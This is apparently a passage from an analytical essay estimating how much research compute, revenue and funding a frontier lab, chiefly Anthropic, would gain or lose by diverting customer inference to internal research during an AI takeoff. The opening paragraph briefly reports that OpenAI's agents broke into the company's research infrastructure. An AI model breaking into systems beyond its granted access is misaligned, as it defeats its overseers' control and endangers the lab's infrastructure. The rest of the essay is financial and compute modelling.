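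In its reply, Anthropic identified a weakness in the internal-only proposal. A model that is hard to control could do damage from inside a lab, where it may have access to research code and many chips. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the company's research infrastructure in July.

An internal-only policy could indirectly divert chips from customers to research. If a competitor released a better model, customers might leave, which would free their chips for research even if the lab hadn't planned it. Anthropic would be vulnerable because models less than about six months old brought in most of its third-quarter revenue. Executives could also decide that a model too dangerous to sell was more valuable for research, and give it chips that had been serving customers. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 includes delayed releases for much the same reason.

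The effect on customers depends on what a lab offers instead. Mills describes one option in which companies keep their frontier models internal but let outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics. Those products would still need chips, perhaps a lot of them. If a lab instead stopped training, as some employees advise, many of its research chips would lose their main purpose, and selling more inference to customers would be an obvious way to pay for them.

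## How much customer inference could move to research

If Anthropic had stopped serving customers in the second quarter of 2026 and moved all the compute it used for them to research, its research compute would have risen by about 45%. Labs' compute normally grows by that much within three or four months. Research would have sped up by less than 45%, partly because many of the chips would have been better suited to running AI researchers than to training a large new model.

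### The diversion formula

Call a lab's total compute 1 and its serving share s, which leaves 1 − s for research. If the lab diverts a fraction f of its customer inference, research gains f × s. Dividing the new amount of research compute by the old amount gives:

research multiplier = (1 − s + f × s) ÷ (1 − s) = 1 + f × s ÷ (1 − s)

With a serving share of 0.31 and full diversion (f = 1), the multiplier is 1 + 0.31 ÷ 0.69, or 1.45.

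| Serving share | Half diversion | Full diversion | Labs it may describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/7 (29%) | 1.2 | 1.4 | Anthropic in the first half of 2026; the leading company in AI 2027's forecast for 2026 |
| 0.31 | 1.22 | 1.45 | Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026; OpenAI in 2026, if its projections hold |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 | OpenAI in 2025, using press figures |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3 | Possibly Google DeepMind, at the high end of a very rough range |

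The estimate that customers received 0.31 of Anthropic's compute combines the compute bill in Anthropic's filing with an outside figure for its inference margin. It is consistent with Downing's report that customers received less than a third. The estimate of 1/2 for OpenAI may be too high, because the audited accounts suggest that research received a larger share. Counting Microsoft's machines could raise the customer share to as much as two-thirds, but OpenAI doesn't control those machines, so it couldn't have used them to triple its research compute.

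Errors in the serving share matter more when the share is large. An error of one percentage point changes the full-diversion multiplier by about 0.02 when the share is 31% and by about 0.09 when it is two-thirds.

Customer inference's share of compute should ideally be measured in chips, because the lab would be moving chips, but most of the evidence is in dollars. The earlier estimate is that customers used 22–30% of Anthropic's chips in the third quarter of 2026. Moving all of those chips to research would multiply the compute Anthropic has for non-customer work by 1.28 to 1.43.

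### Months of ordinary growth

A lab whose research compute triples every year would get the extra 45% anyway if it waited. The length of the wait is:

months = 12 × ln(research multiplier) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

With a multiplier of 1.45 and threefold growth, this is 12 × 0.371 ÷ 1.099, or about four months. With fourfold growth, it is 12 × 0.371 ÷ 1.386, or a little over three months.

| Research multiplier | Months at threefold growth | Months at fourfold growth |
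|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.45 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 9.5 |

Fourfold growth is probably the better assumption for chips, since OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year through 2025. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five to six gigawatts at the end of 2026, which would be about another fourfold increase in H100 equivalents. Anthropic's compute could be growing faster, since its spending quadruples each year. If each dollar also bought 30% more computing every year, as has been typical, Anthropic's capacity would grow 5.2-fold a year and full diversion would be worth only 2.7 months. However, chip rental prices rose in 2026, so a dollar may not have bought more this year.

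Judging by its recent accounts, Anthropic probably added more research compute in one quarter by buying it than it could have added by turning away every customer. Its spending on compute other than customer inference rose from about $3.8 billion in the second quarter to $7.3 billion in the third, if its inference margin stayed at 85%. Even if $1.4 billion of the third-quarter amount was a premium for short-term capacity, the rest was 54% more than the second-quarter total.

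Diverting compute from customer inference raises research compute once but doesn't make it grow faster afterward. Suppose a lab has 1 million H100 equivalents, uses 690,000 of them for research, and triples its fleet every year. Without diversion, research has 2.07 million after one year and 6.21 million after two. If the lab diverts all its customer inference compute, research has 3 million and 9 million. Research compute stays at 1.45 times its original path, a lead of about four months, for as long as the lab serves no customers.

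The lead disappears if the lab starts serving customers again. It could also disappear if the lost revenue makes the lab buy fewer chips. If the lab's total compute grew twofold a year instead of threefold, after 11 months it would have less research compute than if it had never diverted any from customers.

### From compute to research speed

More compute speeds up research less than proportionally, partly because a lab usually runs its most promising experiments first, so additional ones are less likely to produce useful results. Separate teams may also discover the same thing. An experiment that has to run for a month still takes a month, even if the lab can run others at the same time. People may also be in short supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that extra inference is worth less in research when human labor doesn't grow with it.

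A simple way to include these effects is to raise the research multiplier to a power b:

speed multiplier = (research multiplier)^b

A 1% increase in research compute then speeds up research by about b%. The value of b is unknown, so the table covers several.

| b | Basis | Speed with 1.45 times the compute | Speed with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Non-labor share of research spending in general | 1.12 | 1.23 |
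| 0.45 | Exponent that Ryan Greenblatt uses for research compute | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | Compute's share of OpenAI's research costs in 2025 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 1 | Compute is the only limit | 1.45 | 2.00 |

The lowest value comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which gives cognitive labor an exponent of 0.7 and leaves 0.3 for everything else, because labor accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in US government data. But the essay models technological progress across society, and a frontier AI lab spends far more on equipment than most research organizations do. At OpenAI in 2025, compute made up about 70% of the combined spending on research staff and research compute, so the same reasoning would give compute an exponent of about 0.7. Both values are inferred from budget shares, which match the exponents only if the budget is divided well.

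The essay's equation also has a separate exponent for the lower returns on doing more research at once. If doubling staff and compute together made research only 1.5 times as fast, the 0.7 would fall to about 0.41. At a serving share of 0.31, diverting all serving compute to research would then speed it up by 16% instead of 30%.

A lab that diverted everything for three months would gain about 16 extra days of research if b is 0.45 and about 27 if b is 0.7. It would gain 41 extra days if compute were the only limit.

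A takeoff could push b closer to 1, because a lab could use the extra chips to expand both its research labor and its experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an argument by Epoch AI that, if experiments and insight are complements, an acceleration driven by better software can last only until a lab runs short of compute. If that argument is right, diverted chips would be especially valuable because they would relieve the shortage.

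But by that stage, the lab may have little customer compute left to divert. AI 2027 forecasts that serving customers will use 13% of the leading company's compute at the end of 2027. Moving all of it to research would raise research compute by 15%, about as much as six weeks of growth at the forecast's 3.4-fold yearly rate.

### What serving chips can do for research

All these multipliers are based on the assumption that a chip is equally useful wherever the lab moves it. But its usefulness depends on the kind of research, and moved chips are hardest to use for a single large training run.

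During such a run, each group of chips processes some data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups must then combine their results before they can continue. If a model has a trillion parameters and each change takes two bytes, the changes total two terabytes per step. A network link carrying one terabit per second would need 16 seconds to move them, possibly longer than the calculation took. Labs can reduce the traffic by combining results less often, but this may make the training less effective.

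Chips that serve customers don't need connections as fast as those used for large training runs, so a lab can spread them over many sites. Anthropic's expanded agreement with Amazon, for example, includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe to serve customers there. Even chips on the same continent can be hard to combine for a large training run. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI rented an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024 but had only about 100,000 in one well-connected cluster, and it doubts that OpenAI could have combined data centers for a larger run.

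Training also takes more memory than serving. Serving a model can take one byte per parameter or less, while a common training method takes about 16 because it stores several numbers for each parameter. At those rates, a trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 13 H100s for serving, not counting its text caches, but would need at least 200 for training. A lab that had arranged its serving chips in small groups would have to connect many of those groups before it could train a large model.

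Some chips are also much better at inference than at training. The chip company Cerebras makes one that can read its memory about 5,800 times as fast as an H100 can, which is excellent for generating text quickly. But this memory holds only 44 gigabytes, about half as much as an H100's, so the chip is poorly suited to the memory demands of training.

Anthropic may have less trouble with mixed chips than most labs. The company says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, so it already has training software for all three. The system that assigns work to them took years to build, according to Forlini. Researchers might still have to adapt an experiment written for one kind of chip before running it on another.

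Each night, when demand falls, DeepSeek moves some of the machines that serve its customers to research and training, as *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) explains. It serves customers on the same model of Nvidia chip that it uses for training, and with the same number formats. This is good evidence that a lab can technically move inference compute to research, although DeepSeek does so on a small scale. On one day in February 2025, its service peaked at 278 machines with eight chips each. Anthropic had more than 500 times that much compute at the end of the year.

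Several kinds of research would fit scattered serving chips well:

- AI labor is nearly the same work as serving a customer. The chips may already have a suitable model loaded, and each agent can work on its own and exchange only text with the others.
- Synthetic data also consists of text from many independent sessions. If the lab needs some chips back, it can stop a session and lose very little.
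- Small experiments, such as Jaffe and Sherburn's single-chip tests, can run on one machine or at one site.

Reinforcement learning falls between these uses and a conventional training run. Chips at scattered sites can generate the model's attempts at tasks and send them as text to a central cluster, which updates the model and sends it back. AI 2027 forecasts that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, will fall from 60% of training compute in 2024 to 5% by late 2027, with later stages, including reinforcement learning, taking the rest. If that is right, more of training may work this way, and slow networks between sites will matter less in a takeoff than they did in 2024.

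The lab would still lose something if it could use the diverted chips only for AI labor. Consider a lab with 100 units of compute, of which 31 serve customers, 10 run AI researchers and 59 run their experiments. (The example ignores final training runs.) Suppose research output follows the formula used for AI 2027's split, with an exponent of 0.15 for labor, which makes the lab's current split of research compute nearly ideal.

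| Where the 31 units go | AI labor | Experiments | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to present use | 14.5 | 85.5 | 45% |
| All to experiments | 10 | 90 | 43% |
| All to AI labor | 41 | 59 | 24% |

Sending everything to AI labor gives about half the benefit, because four times as many researchers would share the same experiments. If labor and experiments are strong complements, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two models, the benefit would be close to zero. If they are strong substitutes, as in the other, it could be much larger than 24%. A lab might avoid the problem by running its AI researchers on the former serving chips and giving experiments the better-connected chips those researchers had used. That would free only 10 units in this example, so at least some of the serving chips would also have to run experiments.

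A lab may not be able to move all of its customer inference compute to research. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, or roughly a quarter of its customer inference, ran Claude inside Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's own services. If Anthropic still can't move a quarter of its customer inference, the full-diversion multiplier falls from 1.45 to 1.34. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue now comes through cloud companies' marketplaces, and if it couldn't move that share of its customer inference, the multiplier would be 1.23. The cloud companies also do their own research, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs," which they would have more reason to do in a takeoff.

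### Steps short of full diversion

A lab could start by running research on serving chips when customers don't need them. On the day for which DeepSeek gave figures, its service used an average of 226.75 machines, 18% below the peak of 278. A lab that reserves enough chips for its busiest hour and leaves the spare ones idle could recover a similar share. If serving takes 31% of the lab's compute, that would raise research compute by about 8% without turning any customers away.

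The true gain could be smaller for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose customers span many time zones, which probably makes demand steadier. Anthropic may also have captured some of this gain already, since it schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Chips that are free only at night are best suited to short experiments and AI labor, because a long training run would have to stop every morning or shrink to fewer chips.

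Cutting free use would release much more compute at OpenAI. If free users still account for a third to a half of its inference spending, as they did in 2025, and serving customers takes 32% of its compute, ending free use would raise research compute by 16–24%. Halving free users' allowances would raise it by roughly half as much. There is no comparable figure for Anthropic.

A lab could free compute for research by capping paying customers' total use or their use at busy hours. If serving takes 31% of the lab's compute, cutting total use by 10% would give research about 4% more. A cap at busy hours moves some use to quieter ones, so the lab can reserve fewer chips for the peak. But that use would take up some of the night-time chips that research wanted, so the lab can't count both savings in full. Axios reports that Anthropic capped use during peak hours in 2026 and that OpenAI responded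 by saying it would double its own limits. A lab that tightens its limits when its competitors don't may lose customers.

The effect of higher prices depends on how strongly customers react. If use were inversely proportional to price, a 25% price increase would reduce use by 20%, leave revenue unchanged and increase research compute by 9%. If customers reacted half as strongly, use would fall by about 11%, research compute would rise by 5% and revenue would also rise. Businesses that have built Claude or ChatGPT into their work might react weakly at first and more strongly once they have had time to switch.

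A lab could also keep serving every customer but use smaller models. If compute use is proportional to list prices for output, moving a customer from Anthropic's most expensive model to Claude Opus 5.5 would save 60% of the compute used to serve that customer. Moving half of customer inference this way would free 30% of all customer inference compute and raise research compute by 13%. The saving would shrink if the smaller model needed more attempts to finish the same job.

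| Step | Customer inference freed | Increase in research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Using idle serving chips at off-peak hours | 18% | 8% |
| Ending free use at OpenAI | 33–50% | 16–24% |
| Cutting paying customers' use by 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Raising prices by 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Moving half of customer inference to a model that costs 60% less | 30% | 13% |

The OpenAI row uses a serving share of 32%, and the other rows use 31%. Only the off-peak and free-use rows are based on reported usage or spending. The others show what would happen under the assumed changes.

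The steps partly overlap, because each applies to the inference that the others leave. Together, off-peak use, the price increase and smaller models would leave 0.82 × 0.80 × 0.70, or 46%, of the original customer inference. Research compute would rise by 24%, slightly more than from diverting half of customer inference, and the lab would still serve most of its customers.

A growing lab could instead keep customer inference at its present level and give every new chip to research. If a lab starts with 31 units for customers and 69 for research, and its fleet triples in a year, it would then have 269 units for research, compared with 207 if it had kept the same split. That is a gain of 30%, or two-thirds of the gain from moving all customer inference to research. After four months the gain would be only 14%, so a lab that expected a takeoff to last a few months would get much less from waiting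 for new chips than from taking those its customers already use.

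## What diversion would cost in revenue and funding

Anthropic would lose up to about $6.70 of revenue for every dollar of compute it moved from customers to research. So if it can buy or rent more chips in time, it gets far more research compute by serving customers and spending the revenue on chips. Diversion makes sense when new chips would arrive too late, or when a few weeks of extra progress are worth more to the lab than the lost revenue. Anthropic has enough cash to go without customers for several months, but its contracts for future compute would use up that cash in a little over two years.

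### Revenue lost per dollar of compute

The loss depends on the inference gross margin:

revenue lost per dollar of serving compute = 1 ÷ (1 − inference gross margin)

At a margin of 85%, this is 1 ÷ 0.15, or $6.67. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) supports that margin, citing a figure from the prospectus that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15% of revenue. The true loss is somewhat smaller, because other costs, such as the cut that cloud companies take on sales of Claude, fall along with revenue. If those costs were 10% of revenue, Anthropic would lose $6.00.

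Diverting a dollar of compute from customers used to cost much less in lost revenue. The $2.4 billion spent on serving customers was 135% more than a year earlier, so serving them cost about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, or about $1.14 for each dollar of serving compute.

Revenue per megawatt gives a similar result for 2026. Parekh cites a calculation by The Information for a new campus in Louisiana with 245 megawatts of usable computing. Opening the campus a month early could bring in $1.3 billion if all its computing served customers, compared with about $200 million in chip leases. That revenue equals about $64 million per megawatt per year, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than $60 million.

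AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* gives a much lower figure for Anthropic, $21.4 billion per gigawatt, or about $21 million per megawatt, because it divides revenue by the company's whole fleet, including research chips. The higher figure is the right one for estimating the revenue lost to diversion, because only the serving chips bring in revenue.

Anthropic had about 850 H100 equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025. At $60 million in annual revenue per megawatt, each would earn about $8 an hour. Google pays SpaceX about $4.50 an hour for the same amount of compute, three times the $1.50 that a long contract might cost. The revenue from one hour of serving customers would pay for 1.8 hours of research on rented chips at Google's price, or more than five hours at $1.50.

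This comparison holds only while labs can buy more chips. Epoch AI points out that the top labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, so they can still grow by taking capacity from other buyers. It expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how many chips the world makes. Extra revenue might then mostly raise chip prices, which would make diversion more attractive.

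### Customers who bring in less

Customers differ greatly in how much they pay for the compute they use.

| Customers | Revenue per dollar of serving compute |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, additional sales at a 90% margin | $10.00 |
| Anthropic, average at an 85% margin | $6.67 |
| OpenAI, average in its 2026 projections | $2.55 |
| OpenAI, average in 2025 at a 33% margin | $1.49 |
| Hypothetical heavy user of a $200 Claude subscription | $1.33 |
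| ChatGPT's free users | about $0.25 |

The hypothetical subscriber pays $200 a month for Claude usage that would cost $1,000 at API prices. If serving costs 15% of the API price, Anthropic spends $150 a month on that subscriber. The figure for free users comes from comparing OpenAI's advertising revenue, about $1 billion a year in August 2026, with the roughly $4 billion that free use cost in 2025.

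Diverting a customer's compute is cheaper than buying the same chips if the customer brings in less than a dollar of revenue per dollar of compute. ChatGPT's free users meet that condition if only their present revenue counts. But some of them will subscribe later, and OpenAI would also lose the chance to show them more advertisements.

A lab could therefore lose less revenue by choosing which customers to turn away. According to Sacra, about 11,900 large customers brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. If Anthropic had dropped all the smaller customers in the third quarter, it would have lost about $4.4 billion in revenue. Moving their compute to research would have increased research compute by about 9%, if they used compute in proportion to what they paid and serving took an estimated 26% of the lab's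 total. The gain would have been larger if many of them were subscribers who used a lot of compute for a fixed price.

### When time matters more than money

New chips take time to arrive, so the choice between buying and diverting depends on how long the lab expects the takeoff to last. Suppose that the revenue from one chip serving customers can rent m chips for research, that rented chips arrive after a wait of T months, and that only research done in the next D months matters. Diverting one chip gives D chip-months of research. Leaving it with customers gives m × (D − T), because revenue earned in the last T months buys chips that come too late. The two are equal when:

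D = T × m ÷ (m − 1)

| Research chips rented per serving chip (m) | 3-month wait | 6-month wait | 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 (Anthropic's average, at its usual cost of compute) | 3.5 months | 7.1 months | 14 months |
| 2.55 (OpenAI's 2026 projections) | 4.9 months | 9.9 months | 20 months |
| 1.8 (Anthropic, at the price Google pays SpaceX) | 6.8 months | 13.5 months | 27 months |

Diversion gives more research compute if the takeoff is shorter than the time in the table. With a six-month wait and ordinary prices, Anthropic should divert only if it expects the important part of the takeoff to be over within about seven months. At SpaceX's price, the threshold is about 13 months.

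The formula assumes that money limits how many chips the lab can order. That isn't true of Anthropic at the moment, because it could order chips with cash it already has. It could divert its serving chips without cutting those orders, and the lost revenue would reduce its purchases only later. The $6.70 figure therefore overstates the near-term cost to research for a lab with that much cash.

At the 26% serving share estimated for the third quarter, diverting all of Anthropic's serving compute to research for three months would have given it about 13 to 21 extra days of research, depending on how strongly compute limits progress. Revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion, so each extra day would have cost $0.8–1.3 billion. The full $17.0 billion is about 1.1% of the $1.5 trillion at which Sacra values the company. If two or three weeks of extra progress at the right moment raised Anthropic's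 value by more than that, shareholders would gain, provided the company suffered no other losses.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of November 2, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports. Almost all of the money is for compute and infrastructure. Sacra gives the schedule, from which the yearly averages follow:

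| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| After 2030, almost all by 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

A later amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion and the first year's payments to $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These increases are too small to matter here.

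Anthropic would owe much of this money even if it had no customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, all payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. But Anthropic pays only as these companies deliver the capacity, so a late data center would delay payment.

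Other agreements are easier to leave. Either side can end Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Forlini puts all of Anthropic's deals with SpaceX through 2029 at up to $120.5 billion. Canceling the contract would save money after a failed diversion, but it wouldn't help much during one, because the lab would lose compute it wanted for research.

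Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay for its compute if demand falls short. Deliberately halting sales would leave it with far less revenue than that scenario assumes.

### Anthropic on half its revenue, or none

On September 30, 2026, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion. It could also borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements. Without any revenue, the $131.9 billion would last about 1.9 years if payments stayed at the $69.8 billion due in the first year.

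Third-quarter operating costs of $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year, give almost the same answer by coincidence. Adding the two figures would count much of the compute twice, because future compute expenses include the committed payments. A better estimate uses the commitments for compute and the operating costs for everything else.

The operating costs include a non-cash charge of about $2.0 billion for matching donations and, Dina reports, $1.1 billion in stock awards. Without these, Anthropic's costs were about $14.4 billion: $9.9 billion for compute, $0.6 billion for cash pay and $3.9 billion for everything else. That $3.9 billion includes cloud companies' share of sales and other costs that would fall with revenue. If half of it depended on revenue, Anthropic would still spend about $10 billion a year on things other than compute after losing every customer.

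The initial public offering (IPO) then raised far more cash than planned. In its prospectus, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised $56–63 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.1 billion shares at $83 and received $91.6 billion before fees. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Adding both amounts to the September balance gives $249.5 billion.

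The table starts from September 30 and holds revenue at a fixed fraction of the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year. It leaves out interest, taxes and new borrowing.

| Customer revenue | Cash used in first year | Cash used per year after that | How long $131.9 billion lasts | How long $249.5 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter rate, no growth | $20 billion | $67 billion | 2.7 years | More than 4 years |
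| Half | $50 billion | $97 billion | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| None | $80 billion | $127 billion | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |

The assumption about costs that depend on revenue hardly affects the result. With no revenue and the IPO money, cash would last 2.2 years if none of those costs fell and 2.5 years if they all disappeared. The rise in commitments after the first year matters much more, and is the main reason the simple estimate of 1.9 years was too long for the cash Anthropic held in September.

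Even the first row shows Anthropic eventually running out of money, although its customers currently cover its costs. Its operating cash flow was $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But its commitments are sized for a much larger company, and Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet them. Diversion would therefore reduce both its current revenue and the growth it needs to meet those commitments.

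Anthropic could afford a short diversion. In six months without customers, it would lose about $34 billion in revenue and save perhaps $4 billion in costs. The net loss of $30 billion is 12% of the cash available after the IPO. Mowshowitz calculates that before the IPO, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

### Customers who might not return

The lab could keep losing revenue long after it resumed service. Suppose Anthropic served no customers for six months and then won back half of them. At the third-quarter rate, it would lose another $34 billion over the following year, as much as it lost during the diversion. The loss would be larger if revenue would otherwise have kept growing.

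Customers can leave easily. Consumption-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, recently moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

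Customers could use the same freedom to switch back if Anthropic returned with a much better model. Many already use several labs' models and change with each release. But a business that had lost its main AI supplier overnight would probably want a second supplier, or a contract with penalties.

Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum payments that customers can't cancel, to make its revenue more predictable. The contracts presumably also oblige Anthropic to provide the service. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of future sales under contract. If Anthropic stopped serving these customers, it would risk losing that revenue and might have to return advance payments or pay damages. The $13.8 billion is less than one quarter's revenue, so breaking the contracts would probably cost less than losing the customers without them.

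The lab would lose usage data as well. Customers try models on tasks that researchers wouldn't think of, and their complaints show where the models fail. Some customer work also supplies training data, as in the sample compute report by Larsen and Dean. A lab with thousands of internal agents could replace part of this data with data from their work, but its research tasks are a narrow sample of what people want from AI.

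### Lenders and the companies that guarantee them

Much of the money for Anthropic's data centers comes from lenders who expect to be repaid from the company's future payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of such debt.

Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go toward interest and repayment. If Anthropic stopped paying, the chip designer Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Broadcom would also cover any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion, but none on the other $4.5 billion.

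Another $15.2 billion, also borrowed, pays for five data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and make available to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Google could take over the lease if Fluidstack missed rent. If a long diversion left Anthropic unable to pay, and Fluidstack then couldn't pay either, Google, the parent company of a rival lab, could end up with that data center during a takeoff.

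Diversion wouldn't break these agreements as long as Anthropic kept paying, though it could make lenders charge more. They accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom guarantees, but wanted 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. If they had charged 8.5% on the $24 billion too, the interest would have been $660 million a year higher, about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Anthropic could afford. A refusal to lend would be much more serious, because Anthropic would have to pay for chips and buildings from its own cash.

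Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Part of its evidence is that investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose steeply. But its case for larger loans depends on continued growth of the labs and the market, and full diversion would remove the revenue that gives lenders confidence.

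Lenders also seem to have been cautious in the autumn. In the October discussion that 许 translates, Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis said that nobody could finance a data center on Anthropic's credit alone, and that the market had recently disliked unprotected exposure to either Anthropic or OpenAI. Broadcom again agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease announced that month. Lenders want these guarantees even while revenue is growing at record speed, so they would be unlikely to ask for less if that growth stopped.

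### Shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and investors' mood changed several times within weeks. The price fell more than 10% on the second day as a wider sell-off in AI shares spread (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). On November 24 it fell another 9%, to below the IPO price of $83, while the AI cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius each lost about 8% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). By December 4 it had recovered to $91.88, after gaining 11% that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

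None of these movements was a response to diversion, so they don't show how investors would react to it. Some might take diversion as a sign that Anthropic was close to a major breakthrough. The fall shows that raising money for AI can become more expensive while a lab's sales are still growing. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes Anthropic as a proxy for AI investment generally, so bad news about its revenue might also hurt the smaller cloud companies that build data centers for it.

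A lower share price would reduce what Anthropic could raise next time, though the company would keep the money from its IPO. If the price had been 20% lower, the shares it sold in November would have brought in $23.5 billion less, enough to cover three and a half months of costs with no revenue. A lower price would also reduce employees' pay, about two-thirds of which was in stock in the third quarter. If the price halved, making up the difference in cash would cost Anthropic about $550 million a quarter.

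Shareholders who disliked diversion could sell their shares but would find it hard to stop Anthropic. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. That gives its directors more freedom to accept a loss of revenue, though they can't ignore shareholders entirely.

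### Paying for internal progress alone

A lab might not need customers if investors or a government would pay for its research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that investors had put more than $90 billion into Anthropic since the start of the year. With the November share sales, the total for 2026 is about $208 billion, which is 2.6 times the amount needed to cover the first year without revenue.

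Anthropic has also told investors that their money will fund a plan that depends on AI doing AI research. In its amended prospectus, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI-driven "dramatically accelerated progress." Investors then paid $83 a share, more than the top of the proposed price range. The prospect of a takeoff evidently did not deter them, and it may have attracted some.

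But investors were also buying a company with rapidly growing sales. In May, they valued Anthropic at $965 billion when its annualized revenue was more than $47 billion, and IPO investors could see that it had since grown to about $81 billion. A lab without customers would have to persuade investors with internal test results, which are hard for outsiders to check and which the lab might want to keep from rivals. Raising $208 billion while sales were growing is weak evidence that a lab could raise even half as much after giving up those sales.

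Suppliers may be the most promising private source of funding. The seven companies that bought $26.0 billion of shares in November mostly make chips or rent them out, so they earn money when Anthropic expands, whatever it uses the compute for. Forlini lists up to $77 billion in further possible financing from Broadcom, Google and Amazon. That would cover most of a year without revenue, if Anthropic could use all of it. But part of the money would return to the suppliers as payment for their products, and they would become more exposed to a customer with no revenue. Google and Amazon might also prefer to keep scarce chips for themselves.

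A government could care more about strategic advantage than profit, but government contracts made up only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $170 million in the third quarter. Replacing all customer revenue would take about a hundred times as much. A legislature might need months to approve such spending, and a government that paid for most of a lab's work would probably want a say in its research and in who could use the results. The US government has already ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models.

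Anthropic already has enough money to fund a diversion of a few months. It would need outside funding after a year or two, when the payments are largest. By then, the research would need to have produced something that investors or officials could recognize as valuable, or the lab would have to sell the results to customers after all.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI would lose less revenue per dollar of diverted compute, mainly because it earns less from serving and has so many free users. Ending free use would release a third to a half of its serving compute and cost about $1 billion a year in advertising revenue, if no subscribers left. But OpenAI has less revenue to cover its other bills. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2026 compute commitment at about $50 billion, against expected revenue of $36 billion, so it already needs at least $14 billion from investors or lenders before paying its staff.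 Without any revenue it would need the full $50 billion from them, so it could give up free users far more easily than paying ones.

Google depends less on selling AI than either company because it profits from advertising. If it diverted compute, it would mostly lose cloud sales, including some to Anthropic, which has promised it at least $121.3 billion.
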